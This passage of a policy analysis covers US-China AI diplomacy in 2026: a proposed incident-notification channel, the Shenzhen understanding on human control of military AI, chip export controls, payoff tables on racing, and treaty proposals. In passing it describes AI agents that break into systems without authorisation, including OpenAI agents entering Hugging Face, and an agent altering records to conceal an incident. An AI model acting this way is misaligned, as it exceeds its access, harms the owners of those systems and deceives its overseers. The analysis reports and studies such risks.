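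1. **The company reports the accident.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the big AI companies to report serious incidents. Bessent said on The Axios Show that the US government's reviews of models were voluntary. A company that fears lawsuits may spend a fortnight investigating before it tells anyone, and until then Washington has nothing to pass on. The company also has to notice, which is harder if the agent has altered the records.

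2. **Officials decide whether the accident is serious enough to pass on.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agent in the example meets Triolo's test, but if it only read some records it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would mean frequent and embarrassing messages. A high one would mean that the first message arrives in the middle of a crisis, on a line that nobody has used.

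3. **Someone in Beijing receives the message and understands it.** Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, based in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He Lifeng can agree to set up a channel, but a Treasury secretary and a vice premier are not the people to interpret a server log on a Sunday morning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the message should reach both leaders quickly.

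4. **Washington says enough to help without giving away secrets.** Chinese engineers would want to know when the agent entered, what it copied, whether it was still running and which software flaw it had used. The flaw is the awkward part. If Washington describes it, China can repair its database but might also use the same flaw against American systems. China, for its part, may not want to reveal what the database contained. Triolo thinks the durability of the channel would depend on how the two governments protect such information. One way round the difficulty is to send only facts that the victim can check against its own records, such as times and network addresses.

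5. **Beijing believes the explanation.** An intelligence agency caught in the act would also call it an accident. Details that match the Chinese records would help, and so would a history of earlier messages that had turned out to be true. Kelly and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue for this reason that the two capitals need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

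The channel is best suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. Sisson draws a similar line between unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks. Criminal attacks fall between these two cases. Bessent worries that anyone can import Chinese open models that have no guardrails and are, in his estimate, 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones. If a gang in a third country used such a model to attack an American bank, neither government would have a company to question. Beijing could still use the channel to deny responsibility and perhaps to help trace the attackers.

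### Whether the channel is in operation

The channel does not appear to be working yet. In September both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it, but a week later Bessent said on The Axios Show that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept. He may have meant only the detailed procedure. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as proposed and under development. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism, but that its scope and operation remained unclear.

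In early December, neither government had still announced whether the channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on events of 5 December. They could have opened it without telling anyone, but both had good reason to announce it in Shenzhen and did not.

Military contacts between the two countries are further along than the AI channel. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce dangerous encounters between their forces. The two militaries are also finishing a memorandum on preventing accidents, although disagreements inside the US administration have slowed it. The AI channel will need named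 groups that meet on a regular schedule, as the militaries do, before anyone can rely on it.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and called this very important, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times (2026) carries China's own account of the meeting, from the state news agency Xinhua.

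| | Bessent, 20 November | China's account, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Major military actions", and in another phrase "any military decisions that SI makes" | AI in general, with no mention of armed forces |
| What it asks for | A human involved in the decision | AI that "always remains under human control" |
| Whose position it is | Both presidents | Xi, on what the two countries should do |
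| Form | Spoken, in an interview | Written |

VOA confirmed on 24 November that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. The United States had not published any account of the meeting by 20 November, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. The White House did not answer a request for more details before Frudd (2026) published *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. Trump partly backed Bessent at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails".

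The public record does not show whether the claim loosely describes Xi's general remark about human control, or whether Xi agreed to a military rule in conversation and preferred not to write it down. In either case, the understanding would cover far more than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of agreement because both governments published the same sentence after Lima.

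Bessent's own phrases also describe different rules. If humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a ship's defence system that fires on an incoming missile by itself would break the agreement. If only a "major military operation" needs a human to start it, the same ship would comply, and so would a general who orders an attack and lets hundreds of drones choose their own targets. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

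Definitions matter because both armed forces want to move faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its enemies can. He supports the understanding, but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, so that a human would still give the order but exercise little judgment. The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous systems. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in the American military have not passed.

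Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That is true of a rule against letting a machine start a war, since neither president would want that to happen, but it is less true of the broader rule, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Each government would want to know that the other was also waiting, and the presidents have not arranged a way to check.

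### The chip rule and the race to win

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Earlier rules restricted direct sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad that used the same chips. The 16 November rule restricts this remote access. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips.

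China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent's Treasury had helped draft the new restrictions, so the official responsible for reassuring China about AI was also helping to limit its access to chips. Most governments reassure and restrict a rival at the same time, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Washington wanted to manage a shared danger or to stay ahead of China.

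Trump's remarks that week gave Beijing more reason to ask. On 19 November he told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he announced the joint guardrails at the White House, then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

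The first two statements are compatible. Trump rejects rules that an international body would write, but he will consider rules that he and Xi agree on. The third is harder to reconcile with either, because if the winner of the race takes everything, a guardrail that slows the leader is not worth accepting. His officials have said similar things. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In October, when The Axios Show asked him about AI executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied that "they should slow down". He was leaving that decision to the companies rather than offering China a slowdown as part of an agreement.

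Qian argues that better measurements of the American lead would not remove this fear, because Americans point to Chinese resources or ambitions that have little to do with frontier AI and conclude that China is about to catch up, whatever the benchmarks show. The perceived need to get further ahead then becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. This argument fits the administration's statements that it leads "by a lot" and that it cannot risk a pause.

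American officials try to reassure Beijing. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", and in the same discussion he insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. China will probably judge him by the chip rules, because they have already affected its companies' plans.

### Does Beijing use the talks to bargain over chips?

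McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued before a Trump-Xi summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The worry is that China will use safety talks to loosen the controls, and that Washington will make valuable concessions in return for promises it cannot verify.

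China cares about export controls on chips. In Geneva in 2024 it refused to discuss AI risks separately from the controls, and in 2026 its commerce ministry made the AI dialogue part of the trade consultations. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, said China "truly cares about" access to technology and the easing of export controls, and predicted that the talks would produce only toothless clauses on risk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing needs to stop the spiral of new controls and that Trump is its best hope of doing so.

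But there is little sign that the bargaining has worked. Washington tightened the controls days before the presidents met, yet Beijing went ahead with the meeting and promised more cooperation on AI. In its readout, Beijing called for managing AI risks and did not mention chips, whereas in its account of the Geneva talks it had complained of American "restrictions and repression". Some Chinese experts had recommended separating the two issues. In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that discussing chips in other meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks.

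China may have moved the argument to a different set of talks. Bessent and He Lifeng handle trade and AI together, so either government can link the two subjects without saying so in a statement. Washington links them as well. McGuire's own proposal would use chip controls to make Beijing more cooperative on safety, which is the same bargain with Washington applying the pressure instead of Beijing.

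Trading chips for safety commitments would favour China unless inspectors could verify those commitments, and inspection of AI is still poorly developed. Beijing could abandon a promise about testing within a day, while Washington could not recall chips that Chinese companies had already installed. This is a good argument against such a trade, but a much weaker one against holding talks.

The incident channel needs very little good faith, because each government gains from learning that a strange attack was an accident, even if it distrusts everything else the other says. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials also stress what Washington could learn about Chinese AI. McGuire partly agrees. At a later panel, he said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could build some confidence, although he thought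 the September results might be close to the most the relationship could produce.

More seriously, a quarrel over trade could end the talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate against the new chip rule. Democrats in the next US Congress, which also takes office in January, have signalled that they will push for stricter controls on AI chips. If the truce collapses, the officials who have to keep the incident channel going would also be imposing tariffs and countermeasures on each other's countries. Moving the channel to technical agencies would protect it better. Sun similarly thinks that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

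### The countries outside a two-power arrangement

Two-power talks also leave out most of the people AI could harm. In the Australian case, an American company's agent entered an Australian government system, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. As an American ally, Australia can call Washington itself, but many other countries have no such relationship with either power.

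Countries outside the dialogue also have no say in the rules. The two governments are supposed to exchange methods for testing models before release. The international network of safety institutes, in which Singapore and Britain do much of the work, has spent two years comparing such methods without China. If the American and Chinese governments settled on their own approach, other countries might have to accept it because they use American and Chinese models. Bessent's plan to roll out American practices and values to the world leaves little room for anyone else to write the rules. Chen Xia similarly accused Washington, but not Beijing, of using the talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

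The strongest argument for a two-power arrangement is that it can start sooner. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, and two governments can agree on a secure line more easily than 193 can. They are also more likely to share sensitive details with one rival than with many delegations. Other countries still benefit if the arrangement prevents a war between the two largest military powers. The September text does not stop either government from warning others or joining wider talks.

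A small agreement can also grow. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross their borders, and a bilateral channel might one day lead to a similar rule for AI. China says it wants something like this. In September, Guo called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

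Other governments cannot count on the United States and China to invite them into their AI talks later. That prospect looks weak for now, because Trump rejected global regulation on the same day that he discussed AI with Xi. His administration treats the bilateral talks as a replacement for wider ones, at least on rules. China gives up little by supporting the United Nations while Washington blocks global regulation.

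Some other countries have started to ask for their own hotline. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a hotline on AI between Western countries and China. She warned that if an AI failure disrupted essential services in several countries at once, governments might mistake a technical fault for a deliberate attack. She also proposed a system for reporting incidents and joint work on testing AI. Her proposal covers more countries than the American one but leaves out most of the world, and Beijing would have to decide whether it wanted a channel to the Western allies as a group.

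## What the cases show for and against US leadership

The table below compares all seven cases, from the Baruch Plan to the US-China dialogue of 2026, on the same six questions. The main rival is the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in every later case.

| Case | Who proposed it | Did the main rival take part? | What the governments wrote down | Follow-up | Did it survive a change of US administration? | Did a rival forum follow? |
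|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Yes, but it rejected the plan | A commission report that had no effect | Talks until 1949 | The talks ended under the same president | No |
| Military AI declaration, 2023 | United States | No | Ten voluntary measures | One full meeting, three working groups | No | No |
| US-China talks, 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Separate accounts, with one matching sentence on nuclear weapons | No second meeting of the delegations | No | No |
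| UN resolution, 2024, and G20 principles, 2026 | United States | Yes, in both | Two voluntary texts | No body for the resolution; the principles await the G20 leaders | The resolution stands, but Washington turned against UN governance; the principles are too new | China proposed its own UN resolution, with US support |
| AI summits and the network of institutes, from 2023 | Britain began the summits, the United States the network | In the summits, not the network | Declarations, joint tests, guidance | Yes | Yes, with Britain now coordinating the network | A Chinese association formed outside the network |
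| Pax Silica, 2025 | United States | No | Two voluntary declarations | A second summit and some pilot projects | Too new | WAICO, which China had already proposed |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Probably the United States | Yes | Two nearly identical announcements | One session of officials; the incident channel is unconfirmed | Too new | No |

In the seven cases, rivals accepted American proposals only when the texts did not oblige them to change what they were doing. China agreed to a sentence on nuclear weapons, to UN and G20 texts that created no duties, and to an incident channel that does not yet seem to work. The Baruch Plan would have required more of a rival than any of these, and the Soviet Union refused it. The incident channel could become the first exception, because it would work only if both governments made their companies report accidents.

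There are only seven cases, and nobody can rerun them with a different country making the proposal. The summits come closest to such a test, because other governments hosted them and both powers attended.

### Who comes, and whose words last

The Atlantic Council commission makes the fullest case for American leadership. It argues that if the United States did not lead on AI safety and security, hostile countries would "fill the vacuum" with their own standards and technology. The commission's model is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it says fifty-nine states signed under US leadership.

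The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less favourable to the argument for US leadership. Ireland had campaigned for such an agreement since 1958, and in August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. China did not join until 1992. The treaty is therefore a better example of two rivals writing a text together, on a subject a small country had raised, than of one leader bringing in the rest.

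The AI cases suggest that American participation matters more than American hosting. Britain and India each got the United States and China to sign a summit text. Washington has secured China's agreement to a shared text only at the UN and the G20, but support for the military summits fell after it lost interest in them. The commission is right that other countries step in when the United States does not lead, though most of those that did were not hostile. Spain and Costa Rica negotiated the UN's Global Dialogue, and Britain took over the network of institutes. China founded WAICO, but it proposed the organization while Washington was still active in several other forums.

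Wording drafted by the US has lasted better than US commitments, as the UN and G20 texts show. Knight recommends that the US also use its influence over drafting in less visible places. She points to two, neither of which requires a summit or a president's attention. One is the code of practice that the EU was writing for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary process that could shape how the EU applies its law. The other is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where engineers agree on terms and tests that companies later follow.

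A government can weaken a new international body by shaping its founding text. Backovsky and Bryson describe this happening to the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted on a clause that the partnership would not develop "high-level AI norms or policy". The steering committee read the clause so broadly that, for at least three years, it barred the partnership's experts from studying how to govern AI. Bryson was one of those experts and found the experience frustrating, so she is not a neutral witness. But the clause is in the published terms, and the second Trump administration made a similar demand at the G20 six years later, when it pressed members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

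### The employees' letter

Some people who build AI models now support the claim that no agreement works without the United States. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 people signed it within a day or two. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies, Notebookcheck reports.

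The signatories worry about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause itself.

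The letter's request is narrower than the Atlantic Council commission's programme. Washington could meet the request by supporting an international effort that Britain or the UN organised. But the US government would have to take part, because no other government has legal authority over most of the companies concerned.

Some of those companies also have an interest in the outcome. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. A rule that slowed every company at once would keep the leaders ahead and spare them from losing customers to a rival that kept going. But these companies also have more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that expectations about AI support roughly 40 percent of the US stock market. It also reports that Altman became more open to pacing after OpenAI's agents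 broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that the concern was sincere.

The administration has not addressed the signatories' central point, that no company could risk slowing down alone. Bessent still said in October that worried executives "should slow down".

The seven cases don't show whether American restraint would reassure a rival, because Washington did not try it in any of them. It came closest in 2024, when it asked China to match a policy on nuclear decisions that the United States already followed. Supporters of US leadership can argue that restraint has never been fairly tested, and critics that a government which never tries it is unlikely to start.

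### When talking changes a decision

A numerical example shows when talks can and cannot help. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back on the most dangerous kinds of AI or to race, without seeing what the other has chosen.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
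| **United States races** | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Each state does best if both hold back. But a state gets nothing if it holds back alone, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Washington puts the probability that China will hold back at *p*, holding back gives the United States 4*p* on average, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds.

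If Washington thinks there is a 0.5 chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If talks raise its estimate to 0.7, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back. The talks can therefore change Washington's choice without a binding agreement or any change in either side's interests. China faces the same calculation, so the talks have to convince each government that the other is likely enough to hold back.

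Promises alone may not raise the estimate, however. A state that intends to race gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint, and its promise would sound the same as an honest one. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. To move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, a government needs to do something that would put a dishonest one at a disadvantage, or that the other government can check. It could give notice of a large training run before satellite images or intelligence reports reveal the data centre's activity, or send incident reports that match the other country's own records.

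Racing alone might pay 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting military advantage. Racing would then be worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. Even if Washington were certain that China would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes among both companies and countries. Changing what each government expects of the other cannot solve it, so they need either verification or different payoffs.

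Verification makes it harder to race alone. Suppose inspectors discover half of all breaches early enough for the other state to start racing as well, which leaves both with 2. Racing against a state that holds back now pays 3.5 on average, midway between 5 and 2. Holding back against a state that races pays 1, midway between 0 and 2. Holding back is again the better choice if *p* is above two thirds, so talks can matter again. Inspectors don't have to discover every breach, but if they discovered a third or fewer in time, holding back would not be the better choice however much the states trusted each other.

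The payoffs can also change without inspectors. If a government comes to believe that the winner of the race could lose control of its own systems, it will value winning less. If that value falls from 5 to 3, the governments are back in the first game. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore help even if neither government believes the other's promises, which is one of the better arguments for the incident channel. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that he still puts a high value on racing alone.

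The example helps to explain the cases in the table. No government gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war, so Biden and Xi could agree without inspections that no machine should be allowed to. But a government that gives up advanced chips or the largest AI models alone could fall behind, and the two countries have no agreement on either.

The real situation is more complicated because the leader and the follower probably value the outcomes differently, other countries and companies also make choices, and governments decide repeatedly. Repeated decisions can encourage cooperation, since a state that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation for years. They help less if one government expects the race to end soon in a permanent victory.

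### The case against treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call dialogue on AI safety "wise" but oppose any binding limits on American AI. They argue that hostile governments would cheat or use the limits to catch up. Components for nuclear weapons can be monitored because they are scarce and hard to move, whereas the cost of training AI is falling. Inspectors would also need deep access to models, data and code, which McBride and Thierer think countries would refuse.

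A treaty on values would probably fail, because people within a single country disagree about how an AI model should behave, and any rule on what models may say could conflict with the free speech protections in the US Constitution. But an agreement on the size of training runs, or on reporting accidents, would not need a shared view of fairness. Governments could also count the chips in a building without reading a company's code, although they would not learn everything about how the company was using the chips.

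McBride and Thierer's claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. After the inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits their argument better, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which it violated, had no inspections. The record suggests that verification matters more than the type of government, and McBride and Thierer's doubts about verifying AI are more persuasive than their doubts about treaties in general.

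They also distinguish dialogue from treaties. Talks can produce notices, shared tests and emergency contacts that would not limit American companies. Bessent's 2026 offers to China, which limited no technology, are close to their position.

### Does the American lead spoil the offer?

Critics say that a proposal from the leading country will look like a way to stay ahead, and the Soviet reaction in 1946 and the Chinese reaction in 2024 both support this view.

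Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends on its terms. If every company paused for a year, American firms would still be seven months ahead when they restarted. A common ceiling on the size of new models would be less favourable to them, because they could keep using their better existing models but could no longer use their much larger supply of chips to train bigger ones. A plan for such a ceiling by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. China would have good reason to reject a pause and at least consider a ceiling, while the US would probably take the opposite view.

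The lead also gives Washington a reason to refuse any deal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief in Washington and Beijing that each country must drop safety rules to win. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules greatly slow companies down, and that winning without safeguards makes a country safer.

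Abiri's strongest argument is that a lead doesn't last long. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentages exaggerate how close the two countries are, but a lead of about seven months is also short. If a state gives up safety rules to gain a few months, its rival will soon have the same abilities, and neither will have the rules. The argument is weaker if AI can soon speed up AI research, because a short lead might then grow. People who expect this are the least likely to accept his reasoning, though some of them also fear the race the most.

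### Exclusion, interests and elections

The evidence that American groups provoke rival ones is mixed. China proposed WAICO before Pax Silica existed, and chip controls seem to have caused more resentment than that coalition did. But the United States was already trying to organise other countries against China well before 2023. Backovsky and Bryson quote Lynn Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer in 2020, who said the Global Partnership on AI should be "a good counter to China". Several of the partnership's experts thought instead that governments were joining together to deal with powerful companies. Even so, a Chinese official who read Parker's remark would have had reason to want a forum that China controlled.

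Abiri argues that Washington presses its allies to deregulate, and that the belief in a race persists because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The G20 principles of 2026, which favour light regulation, fit this account well, but the UN resolution of 2024, with its concern for human rights and poorer countries, fits it less well. The employees' letter also complicates Abiri's account, because people at the companies he has in mind asked their government for a way to slow those companies down. How far American proposals have served American firms has depended largely on who was president.

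The cases support the complaint about elections more clearly than any other. Four of the seven were under way, or had already produced a text, when the presidency changed in January 2025. Of these, only the network of institutes kept meeting without a long break, and it did so with Britain in charge.

A treaty would be harder to drop. McBride and Thierer mention one that the Biden administration signed, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. But the United States is not bound until it ratifies the treaty, which normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties, as they have with missile control treaties. American leadership is therefore most useful when the result can continue without it, and a founder that wants its work to last should share control early. Washington shared control of the network only after it had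 lost interest in running it.

Technology raises a similar reliability problem. The Atlantic Council commission reports that some allies fear an American "kill switch", meaning Washington could shut off their AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. It advises the administration to present the US as a reliable partner rather than a superior one, and to plan with allies how to keep their services running in a crisis. The report came out in June 2026, the same month Washington suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

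### How far publics abroad trust the United States

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

The ten-point US lead over China in these figures supports the view that many people would prefer American rules to Chinese ones. But in most of the countries, fewer than half of adults trusted the United States, so a government that follows an American proposal on AI may have to defend the choice at home.

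People trust the EU most, yet few governments outside it have copied its law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust produces leadership. The choice of countries surveyed helped the EU, since nine were members and China was not included. Pew asked about regulating AI, and people might answer differently if asked who should host talks or inspect a data centre. The survey also took place before the founding of Pax Silica and WAICO and before the suspension of Anthropic's models, so it can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind.

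### Who else could open the talks

Other governments and groups have already tried most of the alternatives to American leadership. The same tests apply to them.

| Who opens | Do both powers come? | What it has produced | Does it survive a US election? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle powers | Yes, to all four AI summits | Declarations, joint tests, guidance | Yes, so far | They depend on American and Chinese technology |
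| The United Nations | China does; the United States has mostly stayed away since 2025 | Resolutions, a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue | Yes, but with less American support | Slow, with no power over companies |
| Scientists | Individuals from both countries | Shared red lines, a report on the evidence | Yes | They cannot commit their governments |
| The United States and China in stages | It depends on both | A detailed proposal; the 2026 dialogue resembles its early steps | Unknown | Other countries join late |

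Middle powers have the best record of bringing the United States and China into the same talks. Tran argues that a capable country trusted by both could also test, certify and monitor AI systems, which the two powers cannot do for themselves. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, and neither Washington nor Beijing would believe the other's account of its own systems, so whoever runs trusted tests and certificates gains influence. Tran compares this with the regulation of medicines, where governments approve many drugs without knowing exactly how they work because they trust the trials and the monitoring that follows.

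Singapore is the obvious candidate for a neutral inspector, since it has led joint tests and has good relations with both the United States and China. But before it could vouch for the most advanced systems, American and Chinese companies would have to let it examine them, and either government could stop the companies from doing so. Middle powers also want different things. The Atlantic Council commission hopes to recruit them into a broad American coalition, and a country that joined one might find it harder to act as a neutral inspector.

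The United Nations can include every country and can continue its work regardless of what Washington decides, but its scientific panel and its Dialogue have no power to inspect. Backovsky and Bryson think the International Atomic Energy Agency succeeds because it combines political decisions with technical work and its staff have some independence. In 2003 the agency's director contradicted the United States over Iraq's weapons, although Washington was the dominant power in nuclear security. Backovsky and Bryson want the United States to lead on AI but "not monopolize" it, and to work with the EU and possibly China. An inspection body that can contradict its main sponsor would be more credible in Beijing but harder for an American president to accept.

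Scientists can speak before governments are ready to. The red lines that Chinese and Western researchers published in 2024 covered AI systems that improve themselves, more than two years before the employees' letter warned of almost the same danger. But governments can ignore scientists, as Roosevelt and Churchill ignored Niels Bohr in 1944. Scientists are most useful for deciding what to measure and which warnings to take seriously, and government negotiators can use their work without political risk.

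### A US-China start that widens later

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI plan, goes much further than anything the governments have discussed. It would stop work towards artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks), possibly for decades. By its estimates, a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before another country did. Under the plan, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that nearly every other state would eventually join.

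The agreement would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict some AI research, because better methods cut the number of calculations needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a legal training run could match one that needs 27 times as much computing today.

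The most useful part for diplomats is a six-stage path, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying ways to verify limits.
2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials open secure lines to each other. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most important AI systems, and they give notice of very large training runs. Other countries can start making similar disclosures.
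3. The two governments lead negotiations on limits and test methods for checking how chips are being used.
4. Other countries join, and the full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on the safety and social problems of superintelligence.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely, if it has found out how.

Moving in small steps reduces the harm from misplaced trust. In the first version of the payoff example, a state that holds back alone gets 0. If an early step puts less at risk and that state gets 1 instead, the required probability falls from two thirds to one half. A government that kept its word on small things would also give the other some evidence that it would keep its word on the next step. But small steps do not remove the temptation to race when a state that races alone gets 5, so the governments would eventually need checks.

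Under the draft, an urgent inspection of a suspected site would need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, which is close to the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The draft compensates for this weakness by giving both governments all the information that its technical staff collect. It also allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence. Doing so against a great power could mean war, as Acheson had pointed out about Baruch's penalties.

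The 2026 dialogue has reached parts of the first two stages, but out of order. The governments have announced an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but have made no promise about cyberattacks on critical systems. The human control that Bessent described is not in writing, and neither government gives notice of its training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full agreement does not exist. But many of the early steps would not require it, and a government that rejects any limit on superintelligence could still want to know about an accident.

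If the United States and China started alone, they would settle the definitions and testing methods before other countries joined. Scher and colleagues expect the others to join because of the two powers' influence, the benefits they could offer and, if necessary, sanctions. Some states have dealt with both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that many would be willing to join something both powers supported. Other countries would have more say if they helped with verification research from the first stage. Singapore and Britain already have government staff who compare testing methods across countries, and they could begin this research before Washington and Beijing agree on any limit.
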